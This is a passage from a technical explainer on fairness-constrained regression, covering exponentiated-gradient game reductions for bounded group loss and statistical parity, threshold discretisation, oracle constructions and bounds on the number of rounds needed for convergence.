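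The suboptimality does not fall in every round. It rose in round 4 because adding another $f_2$ moved the mix further from one half. A program therefore has to compute $\nu_t$ in every round, since progress in one round doesn't guarantee progress in the next.

### Why the average matters and the last round does not

The multiplier keeps switching between 0.755 and 0.538, and the oracle keeps returning either a predictor that violates the cap or one that loses too much accuracy. No single round's predictor is close to the answer, however long the run continues, so using the last one would be a poor choice. But the share of $f_2$ in the average keeps approaching one half. After 101 rounds it is 50.5%, and the overall loss is 0.2206.

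The suboptimality stops improving earlier, at roughly 0.005. The multiplier alternates between two values, and its average settles halfway between them, at about 0.65, instead of at the equilibrium value of 0.6. The trainer could therefore always gain a little by switching to $f_2$. A smaller learning rate would bring the two values closer to 0.6.

A smaller step size would also slow the start. Agarwal and colleagues prescribe a rate of $\eta=\nu/(2B)$ for BGL, which in this example (with $\nu=0.02$) is 0.005 instead of 5. The score would move by only 0.0005 per round, and the oracle would return $f_2$ for the first 1,695 rounds before the multiplier fell below 0.6. The prescribed rate comes from a proof that must cover every problem, so easy problems can often be solved with far larger steps.

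By default, Fairlearn starts with a learning rate of 2.0 and runs at most 50 rounds. After each round, it computes the best mix of the predictors found so far by solving a small optimisation problem that needs no further training. In the example, both predictors are available after round 3, so this step would find the half-and-half mix immediately.

The opposing player could also follow an additive rule. In Diana and colleagues' algorithm for capped losses, each group's multiplier starts at zero and changes by the learning rate times the group's violation, but never goes below zero. With a fixed rate of 5 (theirs shrinks over time), the multipliers in the example are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, and the oracle returns $f_1$, $f_1$, $f_2$, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Group b's loss in the average is then 0.32, slightly over the cap. This run approaches the half-and-half mix from the unconstrained side because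 its first round is plain training, whereas EG starts with a positive multiplier on every group. Under the additive rule, each multiplier depends only on its own group's violations, so the groups no longer compete.

Some algorithms for saddle-point problems converge in their last round. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) compares these with averaging algorithms on a classifier trained to keep its worst group's loss low, using the last round to evaluate the former and the average to evaluate the latter. But the last round can converge to a solution only if a single model is a solution. Hu and colleagues point out that such a model exists if the payoff is convex in the model's parameters. With only $f_1$ and $f_2$ to choose from, neither model is a solution by itself, so adjusting the learning rate can't make the last round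 converge to one.

### How caps relate to the worst-off group

BGL requires the modeller to choose the caps. A closely related goal, minimax group fairness, needs no such choice. It asks for the randomised predictor whose worst group does as well as possible:

$$\min_Q\max_a\ \mathrm{loss}_a(Q).$$

*A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) formulates this goal as minimising the loss on the worst mixture of the groups. The two formulations are equivalent because a weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest group loss.

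Suppose the same cap applies to both groups in the example and the modeller gradually lowers it. At 0.30, the best choice is still the half-and-half mix, because group a's loss is only 0.20. At 0.25, the trainer has to draw $f_1$ a quarter of the time, and both groups and the whole population have a loss of 0.25. Below that, no mix meets both caps, because bringing one group's loss under the cap puts the other's over it. The minimax value is therefore 0.25, the lowest common cap that any randomised predictor can meet, and BGL with this cap gives the minimax solution.

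Throughout this range, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are equally good choices for the oracle when the two groups have equal total weight. Lowering the cap from 0.30 to 0.25 changes only how often each predictor appears in the mix, so a modeller could not infer the cap from the weights alone.

Diana and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the minimax solution directly. The group weights start at the groups' shares of the data, and each round multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of the learning rate times that group's loss. The algorithm subtracts no cap and needs no dummy to hold unused weight, because some group is always the worst off. Hu and colleagues derive the same objective from the BGL game by dropping the overall loss, fixing the multipliers' total at 1 and setting every cap to zero.

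They also criticise this special case because only a perfect predictor can meet a cap of zero, so the constraints themselves guarantee little. This criticism holds if the aim is to give each group a stated level of service. Diana and colleagues' algorithm instead guarantees that the worst group's loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest achievable, which is useful to someone who has no particular level in mind.

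Capping still has two advantages over pure minimax, according to Diana and colleagues. It allows a slightly higher loss for the worst-off group when this greatly reduces the overall loss, and it can be used to choose between minimax solutions that differ in overall loss. Suppose one predictor has losses of 0.10 and 0.30 on two groups, another has 0.30 and 0.30, and no predictor can get the second group below 0.30. Both are minimax solutions, but BGL with a cap of 0.30 selects the first because its overall loss is lower.

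Minimax training often ends with similar losses in all groups, as in the two-predictor example, where each group's loss is 0.25. *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* describes this as the usual tendency. But the equality is a by-product, and Diana and colleagues show that no group has a higher loss under a minimax solution than under a rule that makes all losses equal, while some may have a lower loss.

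## How can parity at every threshold be reduced to finitely many constraints?

The game for statistical parity (SP) needs a pair of multipliers for every group and threshold, so the number of thresholds must be finite. Agarwal and colleagues do this by restricting the predictor to a finite set of scores. Most thresholds then become redundant, and the remaining problem is classification.

### Rounding scores down

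The reduction keeps only the thresholds $\mathcal{Z}=\{\alpha,2\alpha,\dots,1\}$, where $\alpha=1/N$ for a chosen whole number $N$, and rounds every score down to a multiple of $\alpha$. With $N=4$, the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a score of 0.7 becomes 0.5. The notation $\underline f$ means the rounded version of a predictor $f$.

For a rounded predictor, these $N$ thresholds settle all the others. No rounded score lies strictly between 0.5 and 0.75, so anyone who clears a cut-off of 0.6 also clears 0.75. In general, let $\bar z$ be $z$ rounded up to the grid, and let $S_a(z)$ again be the share of group $a$ that scores $z$ or more, now after rounding. Then

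$$S_a(z)=S_a(\bar z)\quad\text{for every group } a,$$

and the same is true of the whole population. The gap between a group and the population at $z$ is therefore the gap at $\bar z$, and a slack that holds on the grid holds at every threshold in $[0,1]$. The threshold 0 needs no constraint because everybody reaches it.

Without rounding, checking parity only at the grid points could miss disparities between them. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.55 and everyone in group 2 scores 0.70. Both groups are above 0.5 and below 0.75, so this predictor passes all four checks, yet a cut-off of 0.6 admits all of group 2 and nobody from group 1. Rounding removes this disparity by giving everyone a score of 0.5. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, use a similar grid for linear models but leave the scores unrounded. Their constraints therefore control disparities only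 at the grid points, and they rely on a fine grid to approximate parity at the thresholds in between.

If everyone in one group scores 0.55 and everyone in the other scores 0.70, whether the groups are far apart depends on the measure. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) limits the difference between two groups' scores at the same percentile. Under the strictest version of its constraint, these groups are 0.15 apart, so a tolerance of 0.15 would permit the predictor. The slack instead limits the difference between the share of a group scoring above a cut-off and the share of the whole population scoring above it. If the groups are the same size, that difference is 0.5 at a cut-off of 0.6, the largest possible for two equal groups.

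### What the rounding costs

To make the loss match the rounded scores, Agarwal and colleagues define a discretised loss

$$\ell_\alpha(y,u)=\ell\big(\underline y,\ \lfloor u\rfloor_\alpha+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big).$$

Here $\lfloor u\rfloor_\alpha$ is the rounded-down score, and adding $\alpha/2$ gives the midpoint of the interval containing $u$. The loss $\ell_\alpha$ also replaces the outcome $y$ with a value $\underline y$ at most $\alpha/2$ away, from a list of at most $2N$ values. Each argument changes by at most $\alpha/2$, so by the Lipschitz condition $\ell_\alpha$ differs from $\ell$ by at most $\alpha$.

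The first theorem in the 2019 paper then compares two randomised predictors. One is any $Q^\star$ that respects the slack at every threshold. The other, $Q_\alpha$, has the lowest discretised loss among rounded predictors that respect the slack on the grid. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{loss}(Q_\alpha)\le\mathrm{loss}(Q^\star)+\alpha,$$

and that $Q_\alpha$ respects the slack at every threshold.

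Rounding $Q^\star$ down changes neither its shares at the grid thresholds nor its discretised loss. The rounded $Q^\star$ is therefore one of the candidates over which $Q_\alpha$ minimises discretised loss, so the discretised loss of $Q_\alpha$ is no higher than that of $Q^\star$. If the outcomes are already on their list, as yes-or-no outcomes are, converting discretised loss to true loss adds at most $\alpha/2$ for each of the two predictors, or $\alpha$ in total. If the outcomes need rounding too, this argument gives only $2\alpha$. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/N$.

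Part of the discretisation error is easy to correct. The discretised loss treats a score of 0.5 as 0.625, but the predictor outputs 0.5, which is somewhat low. Adding $\alpha/2$ to every final score, up to a maximum of 1, corrects this without affecting parity, because everyone with the same score gets the same adjustment.

### Choosing the grid

A finer grid allows more accurate predictions but adds constraints. With two groups and 40 thresholds, the opposing player has 160 multipliers. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024) trace the idea of discretising to Agarwal and colleagues in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, and their own method has the same trade-off.

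They, however, constrain the probability of each individual score instead of the share above each threshold. The two are equivalent under exact parity but not when some slack is allowed, because small deviations can accumulate. Suppose there are 41 possible scores and each group's probability of each score may differ from the population's by 0.01. A group could then be 0.01 below the population on each of the 20 lowest scores and 0.01 above it on each of the 20 highest, which makes a gap of 0.20 at a threshold in the middle. Constraining the share above each threshold prevents this directly.

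Some users may not want parity everywhere. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) point out that pay-transparency rules often focus on medians and quartiles, and lending audits commonly look at approval rates at the cut-offs a lender actually uses. They therefore enforce parity only at a few thresholds. Their scores still come from a fine grid, and for squared loss they prove that the added error from using a grid also shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of grid points. In the reduction, a modeller could likewise delete the constraints at all other thresholds. The model then loses less accuracy, but there is no protection if someone later moves the cut-off, as in the admissions example at the start.

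### Turning the loss into yes-or-no decisions

The grid makes the number of constraints finite. It also lets the trainer treat regression as classification, because knowing a rounded score is equivalent to knowing, for each $z$ on the grid, whether the score is at least $z$.

Start with the lowest score, 0, whose discretised loss is $\ell(\underline y,\alpha/2)$, and raise the score one level at a time. Crossing the threshold $z$ changes the loss from $\ell(\underline y,z-\alpha/2)$ to $\ell(\underline y,z+\alpha/2)$. The loss at any score $u$ is the starting value plus the changes at all the thresholds that $u$ reaches:

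$$\ell_\alpha(y,u)=\ell(\underline y,\tfrac{\alpha}{2})+\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(\underline y,z+\tfrac{\alpha}{2})-\ell(\underline y,z-\tfrac{\alpha}{2})\big]\,\mathbf{1}\{u\ge z\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{u\ge z\}$ is 1 if the score reaches $z$ and 0 otherwise. The sum telescopes: every intermediate loss appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the loss at the final level survives. Now define the cost of answering yes at $z$ as

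$$c(y,z)=N\big[\ell(y,z+\tfrac{\alpha}{2})-\ell(y,z-\tfrac{\alpha}{2})\big].$$

The identity becomes

$$\ell_\alpha(y,u)=\ell(\underline y,\tfrac{\alpha}{2})+\frac1N\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}c(\underline y,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{u\ge z\}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the prediction, so minimising the discretised loss is the same as minimising the average cost of the yes answers. Because the loss is 1-Lipschitz, each cost lies between $-1$ and $1$.

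For half the squared error, the cost has a simple form. The difference between $(z+\alpha/2-y)^2/2$ and $(z-\alpha/2-y)^2/2$ is $\alpha(z-y)$, so

$$c(y,z)=z-y.$$

Answering yes lowers the loss at thresholds below the outcome and raises it at thresholds above. At the top threshold, $1+\alpha/2$ lies outside the range of scores, so Agarwal and colleagues evaluate the loss at 1 instead, which gives $c(y,1)=(1-y)/2-\alpha/8$.

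Let $h_f(x,z)$ be the classifier that outputs 1 if $f(x)\ge z$ and 0 otherwise. The paper's Lemma 1 combines this identity with the fact that a group's share of scores at or above $z$ is the average of $h_f(X,z)$ in that group. The parity constraints therefore depend on the same classifier outputs as the loss. Since $f(x)$ reaches a grid threshold exactly when $\underline f(x)$ does, the training routine can work with unrounded predictors and round only at the end.

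Li and Lin had used the same telescoping sum in *Ordinal Regression by Extended Binary Classification* to predict ranks, such as film ratings from "do-not-bother" to "run-to-see". They made one copy of each example for every question "is the rank greater than $k$?" and weighted each copy by the difference in cost between neighbouring ranks.

An alternative to the reduction is to train a separate fair classifier for each threshold and stack the results into a score. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) shows when this works for yes-or-no outcomes, exact parity, two groups and predictors that cannot use the protected attribute. The stacked classifiers form the best fair regressor for squared loss if everyone the best fair classifier accepts at a stricter threshold is also accepted at more lenient ones. The paper also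 constructs problems in which this condition fails, and then no single score can reproduce all the separate decisions. The reduction avoids this problem because all its decisions come from one $f$, and a score that reaches 0.75 has also reached 0.5.

### Adding the multipliers

The multiplier $\lambda^+_{a,z}$ penalises a share that is too high, and $\lambda^-_{a,z}$ penalises one that is too low. Only their difference, $\lambda_{a,z}=\lambda^+_{a,z}-\lambda^-_{a,z}$, affects the trainer's choice. The multipliers follow the same exponentiated-gradient update as under bounded group loss (BGL). They all start equal, so each difference is zero and the first oracle call is plain training on the discretised loss.

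To see what the multipliers do to the costs, take one person from group $a$, out of $n$ people in all, and raise their score from just below $z$ to just above it. Three things change:

- The average discretised loss changes by $c(\underline y,z)/(nN)$.
- Group $a$'s share above $z$ rises by $1/(np_a)$, where $p_a$ is the group's share of the data.
- The whole population's share rises by $1/n$, which lowers every group's gap by that amount.

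Multiplying the changes in the gaps by their multipliers gives $\lambda_{a,z}/(np_a)-\sum_{a'}\lambda_{a',z}/n$. Adding the change in loss and multiplying everything by $nN$ gives the cost that the trainer faces:

$$c_\lambda(\underline y,a,z)=c(\underline y,z)+\frac{N\lambda_{a,z}}{p_a}-N\sum_{a'}\lambda_{a',z}.$$

The trainer's best response minimises the sum of $c_\lambda(\underline Y_i,A_i,z)\,h_f(X_i,z)$ over all people and all thresholds. The slacks drop out, like the caps under BGL, because they do not depend on the predictor. The factor $N$ appears because the loss is an average over $N$ thresholds, while each parity constraint applies to one. The fairness terms, weighted by group size, sum to zero at each threshold, so raising everyone's prediction over a threshold adds no fairness penalty.

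In an example with $N=4$, the loss is half the squared error, the two groups are the same size, and a student's outcome is 0.5. Too many members of group a score 0.5 or more, so $\lambda_{a,0.5}=0.1$, and all other multipliers are zero. At that threshold, the fairness term is $4\times0.1/0.5-4\times0.1=0.4$ for group a and $-0.4$ for group b.

| Threshold | Cost without multipliers | Cost in group a | Cost in group b |
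|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | +0.219 | +0.219 | +0.219 |

A score's total is the sum of the costs down to its own row, divided by 4. Without multipliers, the scores 0.25 and 0.5 tie at −0.0625, because their midpoints, 0.375 and 0.625, are equally far from the outcome. The multiplier breaks the tie by raising the total for 0.5 to +0.0375 in group a, where 0.25 is now better, and lowering it to −0.1625 in group b, where 0.5 is now better. Group b's total changes even though the group has no multiplier of its own, because raising its members' scores raises the population's share, which narrows group a's gap.

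Most outcomes are not at a tie, so the multiplier has to outweigh a loss of accuracy. The next table gives the totals for two other members of group a, with outcomes of 0.70 and 0.85.

| Score | Total for outcome 0.70 | Total for outcome 0.85 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.1125 | −0.1500 | −0.2625 |
| 0.5 | −0.0625 | −0.1375 | −0.2000 |
| 0.75 | −0.0500 | −0.1625 | −0.2125 |
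| 1 | −0.0203 | −0.1516 | −0.1719 |

The best score for the first student drops to 0.25. The best score for the second is 0.75, because the accuracy gained by crossing 0.75 makes up for the rise in the total at 0.5, where the fairness penalty applies. The second student's total therefore falls, rises and falls again as the score increases, which causes problems for some of the oracles.

### Cost-sensitive classification on all the rows

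Agarwal and colleagues give three ways to compute the trainer's best response with a standard routine. The most direct one copies each person's data once per threshold, which makes $nN$ rows. Each row holds the person's features, a threshold and the cost $c_\lambda$. As before, the label is yes when the cost is negative, and the row's weight is the absolute value of the cost. For the student with an outcome of 0.5, the labels are yes, no, no, no in group a and yes, yes, no, no in group b.

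A classifier of the form "$f(x)\ge z$" that minimises the total cost is exactly the best response, but the data set can be large. In the theory, $N$ grows in proportion to $n^\beta$, where $\beta$ is typically about one half, so the data set has on the order of $n^{1.5}$ rows. With 10,000 people and 100 thresholds, it has a million rows, and the program has to rebuild it whenever the multipliers change.

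The classifier must also work by comparing a single score with each threshold. For the student with an outcome of 0.85, the labels in group a are yes, no, yes, no, and no score can satisfy all four. A general classifier that treats the threshold as one more feature might produce such outputs. Li and Lin can turn inconsistent outputs into a rank by counting the yeses, but their guarantee requires a cost that never falls as the prediction moves further from the truth, and the multipliers can break that condition. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a routine for training classifiers of the right form may not be available off the shelf, though they consider gradient-based routines easy to adapt. Divol and Gaucher list the possible lack of such a routine as a limitation of the method.

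Even with the right form, finding the exact minimum can be intractable. According to Deza and colleagues, training a linear model with a one-sided fairness penalty is NP-hard even with one threshold and a loss of zero, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. That problem is the trainer's best response when only one multiplier is positive and accuracy doesn't matter. Approximation can also be hard in the worst case. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that labels noticeably more than half the examples correctly, even when a simple combination of yes-or-no features labels almost all of them correctly. The oracle is therefore usually approximate, although the reduction to it is exact. In their own experiments, for example, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the classification error with the hinge loss,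 a convex substitute that a linear-programming solver can minimise.

### Least squares on new targets

The other two constructions avoid the factor of $N$ by adding up each person's costs in advance. Define

$$g_\lambda(y,a,u)=\frac1N\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z},\,z\le u}c_\lambda(y,a,z).$$

This is the total from the tables above for giving the score $u$ to a person from group $a$ with outcome $y$. The best response is the $f$ that minimises $\sum_i g_\lambda(\underline Y_i,A_i,f(X_i))$, which has one term per person.

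The only facts about a person that the function uses are their group and rounded outcome, so a program can tabulate it once per oracle call. Rounding the outcomes keeps the table small. With two groups, 40 thresholds and at most 80 outcome values, it has at most 6,400 entries, regardless of how many people are in the data.

Up to this point everything is still exact. But $g_\lambda$ is a step function that can have several dips, and standard training routines do not minimise such functions. Agarwal and colleagues therefore look up the score at which each person's $g_\lambda$ is lowest,

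$$U_i\in\arg\min_{u\in[0,1]}g_\lambda(\underline Y_i,A_i,u),$$

and ask a least-squares routine to minimise $\sum_i(U_i-f(X_i))^2$. Replacing $g_\lambda$ with the squared distance to its lowest point is the heuristic step.

The replacement is harmless if some predictor in the family hits every target, because that predictor minimises every term of the exact sum. Otherwise the routine has to compromise between targets, and the compromise that minimises squared distance may not minimise the exact sum. Suppose the two students with outcomes of 0.70 and 0.85 have identical features, so any $f$ gives them the same score. Their targets are 0.25 and 0.75, and least squares predicts the average, 0.5. The last column of the table shows that the exact sum is −0.2000 at 0.5, which is worse than −0.2125 at 0.75 and −0.2625 at 0.25. The exact best response gives both students 0.25, while least squares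 puts them at the threshold where the multiplier was supposed to reduce group a's share.

The squared distance also weights everyone equally, so a person for whom the choice of score hardly matters affects the predictor as much as one for whom it matters a great deal.

In return, each round is fast. Excluding the training calls, it takes time on the order of $n\log n+|\mathcal{A}|n^{2\beta}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of groups. With $\beta=1/2$ and few groups, this is close to proportional to $n$, the number of rows in the training set.

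### Two weighted copies for a matching loss

When accuracy is measured by something other than squared error, least squares also aims at the wrong kind of fit. The third construction applies to any loss that is convex in the prediction, and it uses a routine for that same loss. It starts from the same targets $U_i$ and makes two copies of each person, with artificial outcomes chosen so that one copy pulls the prediction up at $U_i$ and the other pulls it down. The weights of the two copies add up to 1 and make these pulls cancel exactly at $U_i$. The routine then minimises

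$$\sum_i\big[w_i\,\ell(y_i^{\uparrow},f(X_i))+(1-w_i)\,\ell(y_i^{\downarrow},f(X_i))\big],$$

where $y_i^{\uparrow}$ is the outcome of the copy that pulls up, $w_i$ is its weight, and $y_i^{\downarrow}$ is the outcome of the other copy.

For logistic regression, the artificial outcomes can always be 0 and 1, and the weight of the copy labelled 1 is the probability represented by the target score. Agarwal and colleagues write this weight as $U_i$, which is correct when the score is a probability. With the rescaled score from their example and $C=5$, a target of 0.25 represents a probability of about 7.6%, so the copy labelled 1 gets a weight of 0.076 and the copy labelled 0 gets 0.924. For half the squared error, the two copies are equivalent to one copy with the outcome $U_i$, and the construction reduces to least squares. For some other losses, there may be no pair of outcomes that balance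 at $U_i$, and then no reweighting can make the routine fit that target.

The data set has $2n$ rows and takes the same order of time to prepare as the one for least squares. Agarwal and colleagues expect the matching loss to be better aligned with the original problem. Like least squares, though, it is a heuristic, because it replaces $g_\lambda$ with a convex curve whose lowest point is at $U_i$ and so loses any second local minimum.

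## Why does the average of the rounds converge, and how many rounds are needed?

In the two-predictor example, the multiplier and the oracle's answer never settle, but the average of the rounds approaches the best mix. Freund and Schapire explained why in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996). Their result covers repeated zero-sum games in which one player always plays a best response and the other adapts well enough that, in hindsight, no single fixed move would have done much better. The players' average moves are then close to an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues used this result in their 2018 convergence proof and again in their 2019 proofs for fair regression.

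### The opponent's regret

A player's regret is how much worse it did over all rounds than with the best single fixed move. Suppose there are $K$ constraints: one per group under bounded group loss (BGL), and two per group and threshold under statistical parity (SP). Write $r_{t,k}$ for the amount by which round $t$'s predictor violates constraint $k$. Let $\rho$ be the largest size, positive or negative, that a violation can have. After $T$ rounds of exponentiated gradient (EG), every permitted set of fixed multipliers $\lambda$ satisfies

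$$\sum_{t}\sum_k\lambda_k r_{t,k}\;\le\;\sum_{t}\sum_k\lambda_{t,k}r_{t,k}+R_T,\qquad R_T=\frac{B\ln(K+1)}{\eta}+\eta\rho^2BT.$$

The left side is what the fixed multipliers would have added to the payoff, and the double sum on the right is what the opponent's actual multipliers added. The opponent's regret is therefore at most $R_T$, regardless of which predictors the oracle returned.

Agarwal and colleagues take this bound from a textbook, but the proof is short. It tracks the total weight $W_t=1+\sum_k\exp(\theta_{t,k})$, where the 1 is the weight of the dummy constraint. All the scores start at zero, so the total starts at $K+1$.

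1. The final total is at least as large as the weight of any one constraint, which is $\exp(\eta\sum_t r_{t,k})$. Over the whole run, $\ln W$ therefore grows by at least $\eta\sum_t r_{t,k}-\ln(K+1)$.
2. In a single round, the total grows by a factor equal to the average of $\exp(\eta r_{t,k})$, weighted by each constraint's share of the stake $B$. For $x\le1$, $e^x\le1+x+x^2$. If $\eta\rho\le1$, $\ln W$ therefore grows by at most $\eta\sum_k(\lambda_{t,k}/B)\,r_{t,k}+\eta^2\rho^2$ per round.
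3. The lower estimate cannot exceed the sum of the upper ones. Multiplying both by $B/\eta$ gives
$$B\sum_t r_{t,k}\le\sum_t\sum_j\lambda_{t,j}r_{t,j}+\frac{B\ln(K+1)}{\eta}+\eta\rho^2BT.$$

The left side is now the gain from putting all of $B$ on constraint $k$ in every round. Any other permitted $\lambda$ is a weighted average of such moves and the dummy, so its gain can't exceed the largest of theirs.

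The logarithm comes from not knowing at the start which constraint will matter. The other term comes from always reacting one round late, and it grows with the learning rate because larger steps overshoot more.

### From low regret to an equilibrium

Let $\bar L$ be the average payoff over the rounds as the two players actually played them, $\frac1T\sum_tL(f_t,\lambda_t)$. If the opponent switches from its average play to some other $\lambda$, the payoff becomes

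$$L(\hat Q_T,\lambda)=\frac1T\sum_tL(f_t,\lambda)\;\le\;\bar L+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The equality holds because the payoff is linear in $Q$ and $\hat Q_T$ draws each round's predictor with probability $1/T$. The inequality is the regret bound with the predictors' own losses cancelled from both sides.

If the trainer switches to some other $Q$ instead, the payoff becomes

$$L(Q,\hat\lambda_T)=\frac1T\sum_tL(Q,\lambda_t)\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_tL(f_t,\lambda_t)=\bar L.$$

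The first equality uses linearity in $\lambda$. The inequality holds because the oracle returns an exact best response, so in each round no $Q$ has a lower payoff against $\lambda_t$ than the returned predictor.

So the opponent can't raise the payoff above $\bar L+R_T/T$, and the trainer can't lower it below $\bar L$. The payoff of average play lies between the best the opponent can reach and the best the trainer can reach, so the two players' possible gains add up to at most $R_T/T$. The suboptimality $\nu_T$ is the larger of the two gains, and therefore

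$$\nu_T\le\frac{B\ln(K+1)}{\eta T}+\eta\rho^2B.$$

We can check this on the five rounds of the two-predictor example, where the two players' possible gains added up to 0.024. The average payoff was 0.203, and a multiplier fixed at zero would have raised it to 0.232, so the opponent's regret per round was 0.029, which is larger than 0.024, as expected. The formula for $R_T/T$ gives 0.155 because it has to hold for the worst possible sequence of predictors.

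The proof makes no assumption about the data or the shape of the loss, but both of its steps can easily fail. If a program averages the parameters of the rounds' models instead of drawing one of the models at random, the resulting model's payoff generally does not equal the average of the rounds' payoffs. If the oracle does not return the best predictor, the trainer's inequality can fail, although the opponent's regret bound still holds.

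### How many rounds are enough

With a fixed learning rate, the bound never falls below $\eta\rho^2B$, however long the run continues. If the number of rounds is known in advance, the best rate is $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(K+1)/T}/\rho$, which gives

$$\nu_T\le2\rho B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K+1)}{T}}.$$

To get ten times closer to equilibrium, the algorithm needs a hundred times as many rounds. Agarwal and colleagues start from the target $\nu$ instead. The rate $\eta=\nu/(2\rho^2B)$ makes the fixed term exactly $\nu/2$, and the other term reaches $\nu/2$ after

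$$T=\frac{4\rho^2B^2\ln(K+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds. This is an upper limit, so the algorithm can stop earlier.

For BGL, losses and caps both lie between 0 and 1, so $\rho\le1$. For SP, the gap between a group's share and the population's lies between $-1$ and 1, and subtracting a slack of up to 1 gives $\rho\le2$. Substituting these values, Agarwal and colleagues obtain the following limits:

$$\text{SP: }\frac{16B^2\ln(2|\mathcal A|N+1)}{\nu^2},\qquad\text{BGL: }\frac{4B^2\ln(|\mathcal A|+1)}{\nu^2}.$$

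With two groups, 40 thresholds, $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, the limits are about 81 million rounds for SP and 4.4 million for BGL. If each round needs two training runs of one second each, reaching the limit would take more than five years for SP and about 100 days for BGL.

| Change to the example | Limit for SP | Limit for BGL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 million | 4.4 million |
| 400 thresholds instead of 40 | 118 million | 4.4 million |
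| 20 groups instead of 2 | 118 million | 12 million |
| $B=20$ instead of 10 | 325 million | 18 million |
| $\nu=0.02$ instead of 0.01 | 20 million | 1.1 million |

Using ten times as many thresholds requires only 45% more rounds, because EG multiplies weights. A constraint that starts with a tiny share of the total weight gains weight exponentially while predictors keep violating it, so the number of rounds it needs to dominate grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. The alternative is an additive rule, which takes gradient steps on the multipliers and projects them back under the cap $B$ after each round. Its standard analysis gives a limit of $K\rho^2B^2/\nu^2$ rounds, which is 640 million for the 160 parity constraints and 2 million for two BGL caps. The latter is less than half of EG's limit for the same caps. EG's logarithmic growth therefore helps with parity but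 makes little difference when there are only a few caps.

$B$ and $\nu$ matter far more because they enter as squares. A larger multiplier cap allows larger penalties in each round, so the average needs more rounds to reach the same precision. The theory typically lets $\nu$ fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and $B$ rise in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so that the optimisation error shrinks as fast as the sampling error. The number of rounds then grows roughly as $n^2$, so twice as much data means about four times as many training runs, each on a larger data set. With 10,000 people and both constants of proportionality equal to 1, $\nu=0.01$ and $B=100$, and the limit for SP rises to 8.1 billion rounds.

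### How loose the limits are

The constant $\rho$ accounts for much of the gap between these limits and what easy problems need. In the two-predictor example, both predictors are within 0.10 of the cap, so $\rho$ is 0.1 instead of 1. The next table uses the earlier values, $B=2$ and $\nu=0.02$.

| How the learning rate was chosen | $\eta$ | Limit on rounds | Rounds until the algorithm stops |
|---|---|---|---|
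| Formula with $\rho=1$ | 0.005 | 27,726 | about 5,600 |
| Formula with $\rho=0.1$ | 0.5 | 278 | 54 |
| By hand | 5 | none | 5 |

Knowing the true size of the violations reduces the limit on the number of rounds a hundredfold, and the actual run takes about a fifth of that reduced limit. With $\eta=5$ the bound gives no limit, because its fixed term is 0.1, five times the target. The algorithm still stops, because the alternating predictors cancel each other's errors much better than in the worst case. A modeller can safely try a large learning rate, even a guessed one, because the suboptimality computed for the stopping test is valid whatever the rate.

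### Can another method need fewer rounds?

When there are very many constraints, some of the rounds are unavoidable. Klein and Young's *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig–Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* (2015) studies algorithms that learn about a problem only by calling an optimisation oracle and then combine its answers. It proves that on random problems such algorithms need on the order of $\ln K/\nu^2$ calls, because no smaller combination of answers comes close enough to the optimum. EG's limit depends on $K$ and $\nu$ in the same way, so no other update rule could do much better on these problems.

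A mix of too few predictors can leave the worst group with a higher loss than a larger mix would. Suppose there are 1,000 groups and 1,000 predictors, and each predictor has a loss of 1 on a different group and 0 on all the others. Mixing all 1,000 equally gives every group a loss of 0.001. Mixing only 50 equally gives 50 of the groups a loss of 0.02, and no reweighting of those 50 predictors can lower the worst group's loss below that.

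The lower bound doesn't apply when there are only a few constraints. Cotter and colleagues proved that $K$ constraints never require a mix of more than $K+1$ models, so two caps need at most three. With a single cap, a modeller can find the multiplier by bisection, because the right multiplier is at least as high as the current one if the oracle's predictor violates the cap, and no higher if it satisfies the cap. In the two-predictor example with $B=2$, a call at $\lambda=1$ returns $f_2$ and a call at $\lambda=0.5$ returns $f_1$. The solution is the mix of the two that puts group b exactly at its cap. For any problem with one cap, $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, about a dozen calls suffice, whereas EG's limit is 2.8 million rounds.

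Cutting-plane methods extend this idea to several multipliers. Each oracle answer rules out part of the space of multipliers, and the number of calls grows linearly with $K$ but only logarithmically with $1/\nu$. For the 160 parity constraints, this means a few thousand calls in theory. But one very poor oracle answer can permanently rule out the right multipliers, while in EG its effect fades as the average grows.

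In optimistic methods, which Rakhlin and Sridharan analysed for zero-sum games in 2013, each player expects the next round to resemble the last one. The error can then fall roughly like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, provided both players move in small steps. A best-responding trainer does not move in small steps. In the example, the oracle jumps from $f_1$ to $f_2$ as soon as the multiplier passes 0.6. The trainer could take small steps by keeping a weight for every predictor in the family, but most families are far too large for that.

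Under BGL, the best response is unique and changes continuously with the multipliers if the trainer's loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, as in linear least squares with a ridge penalty. The latest model then approaches the solution as the multipliers approach their equilibrium values, so averaging is unnecessary.

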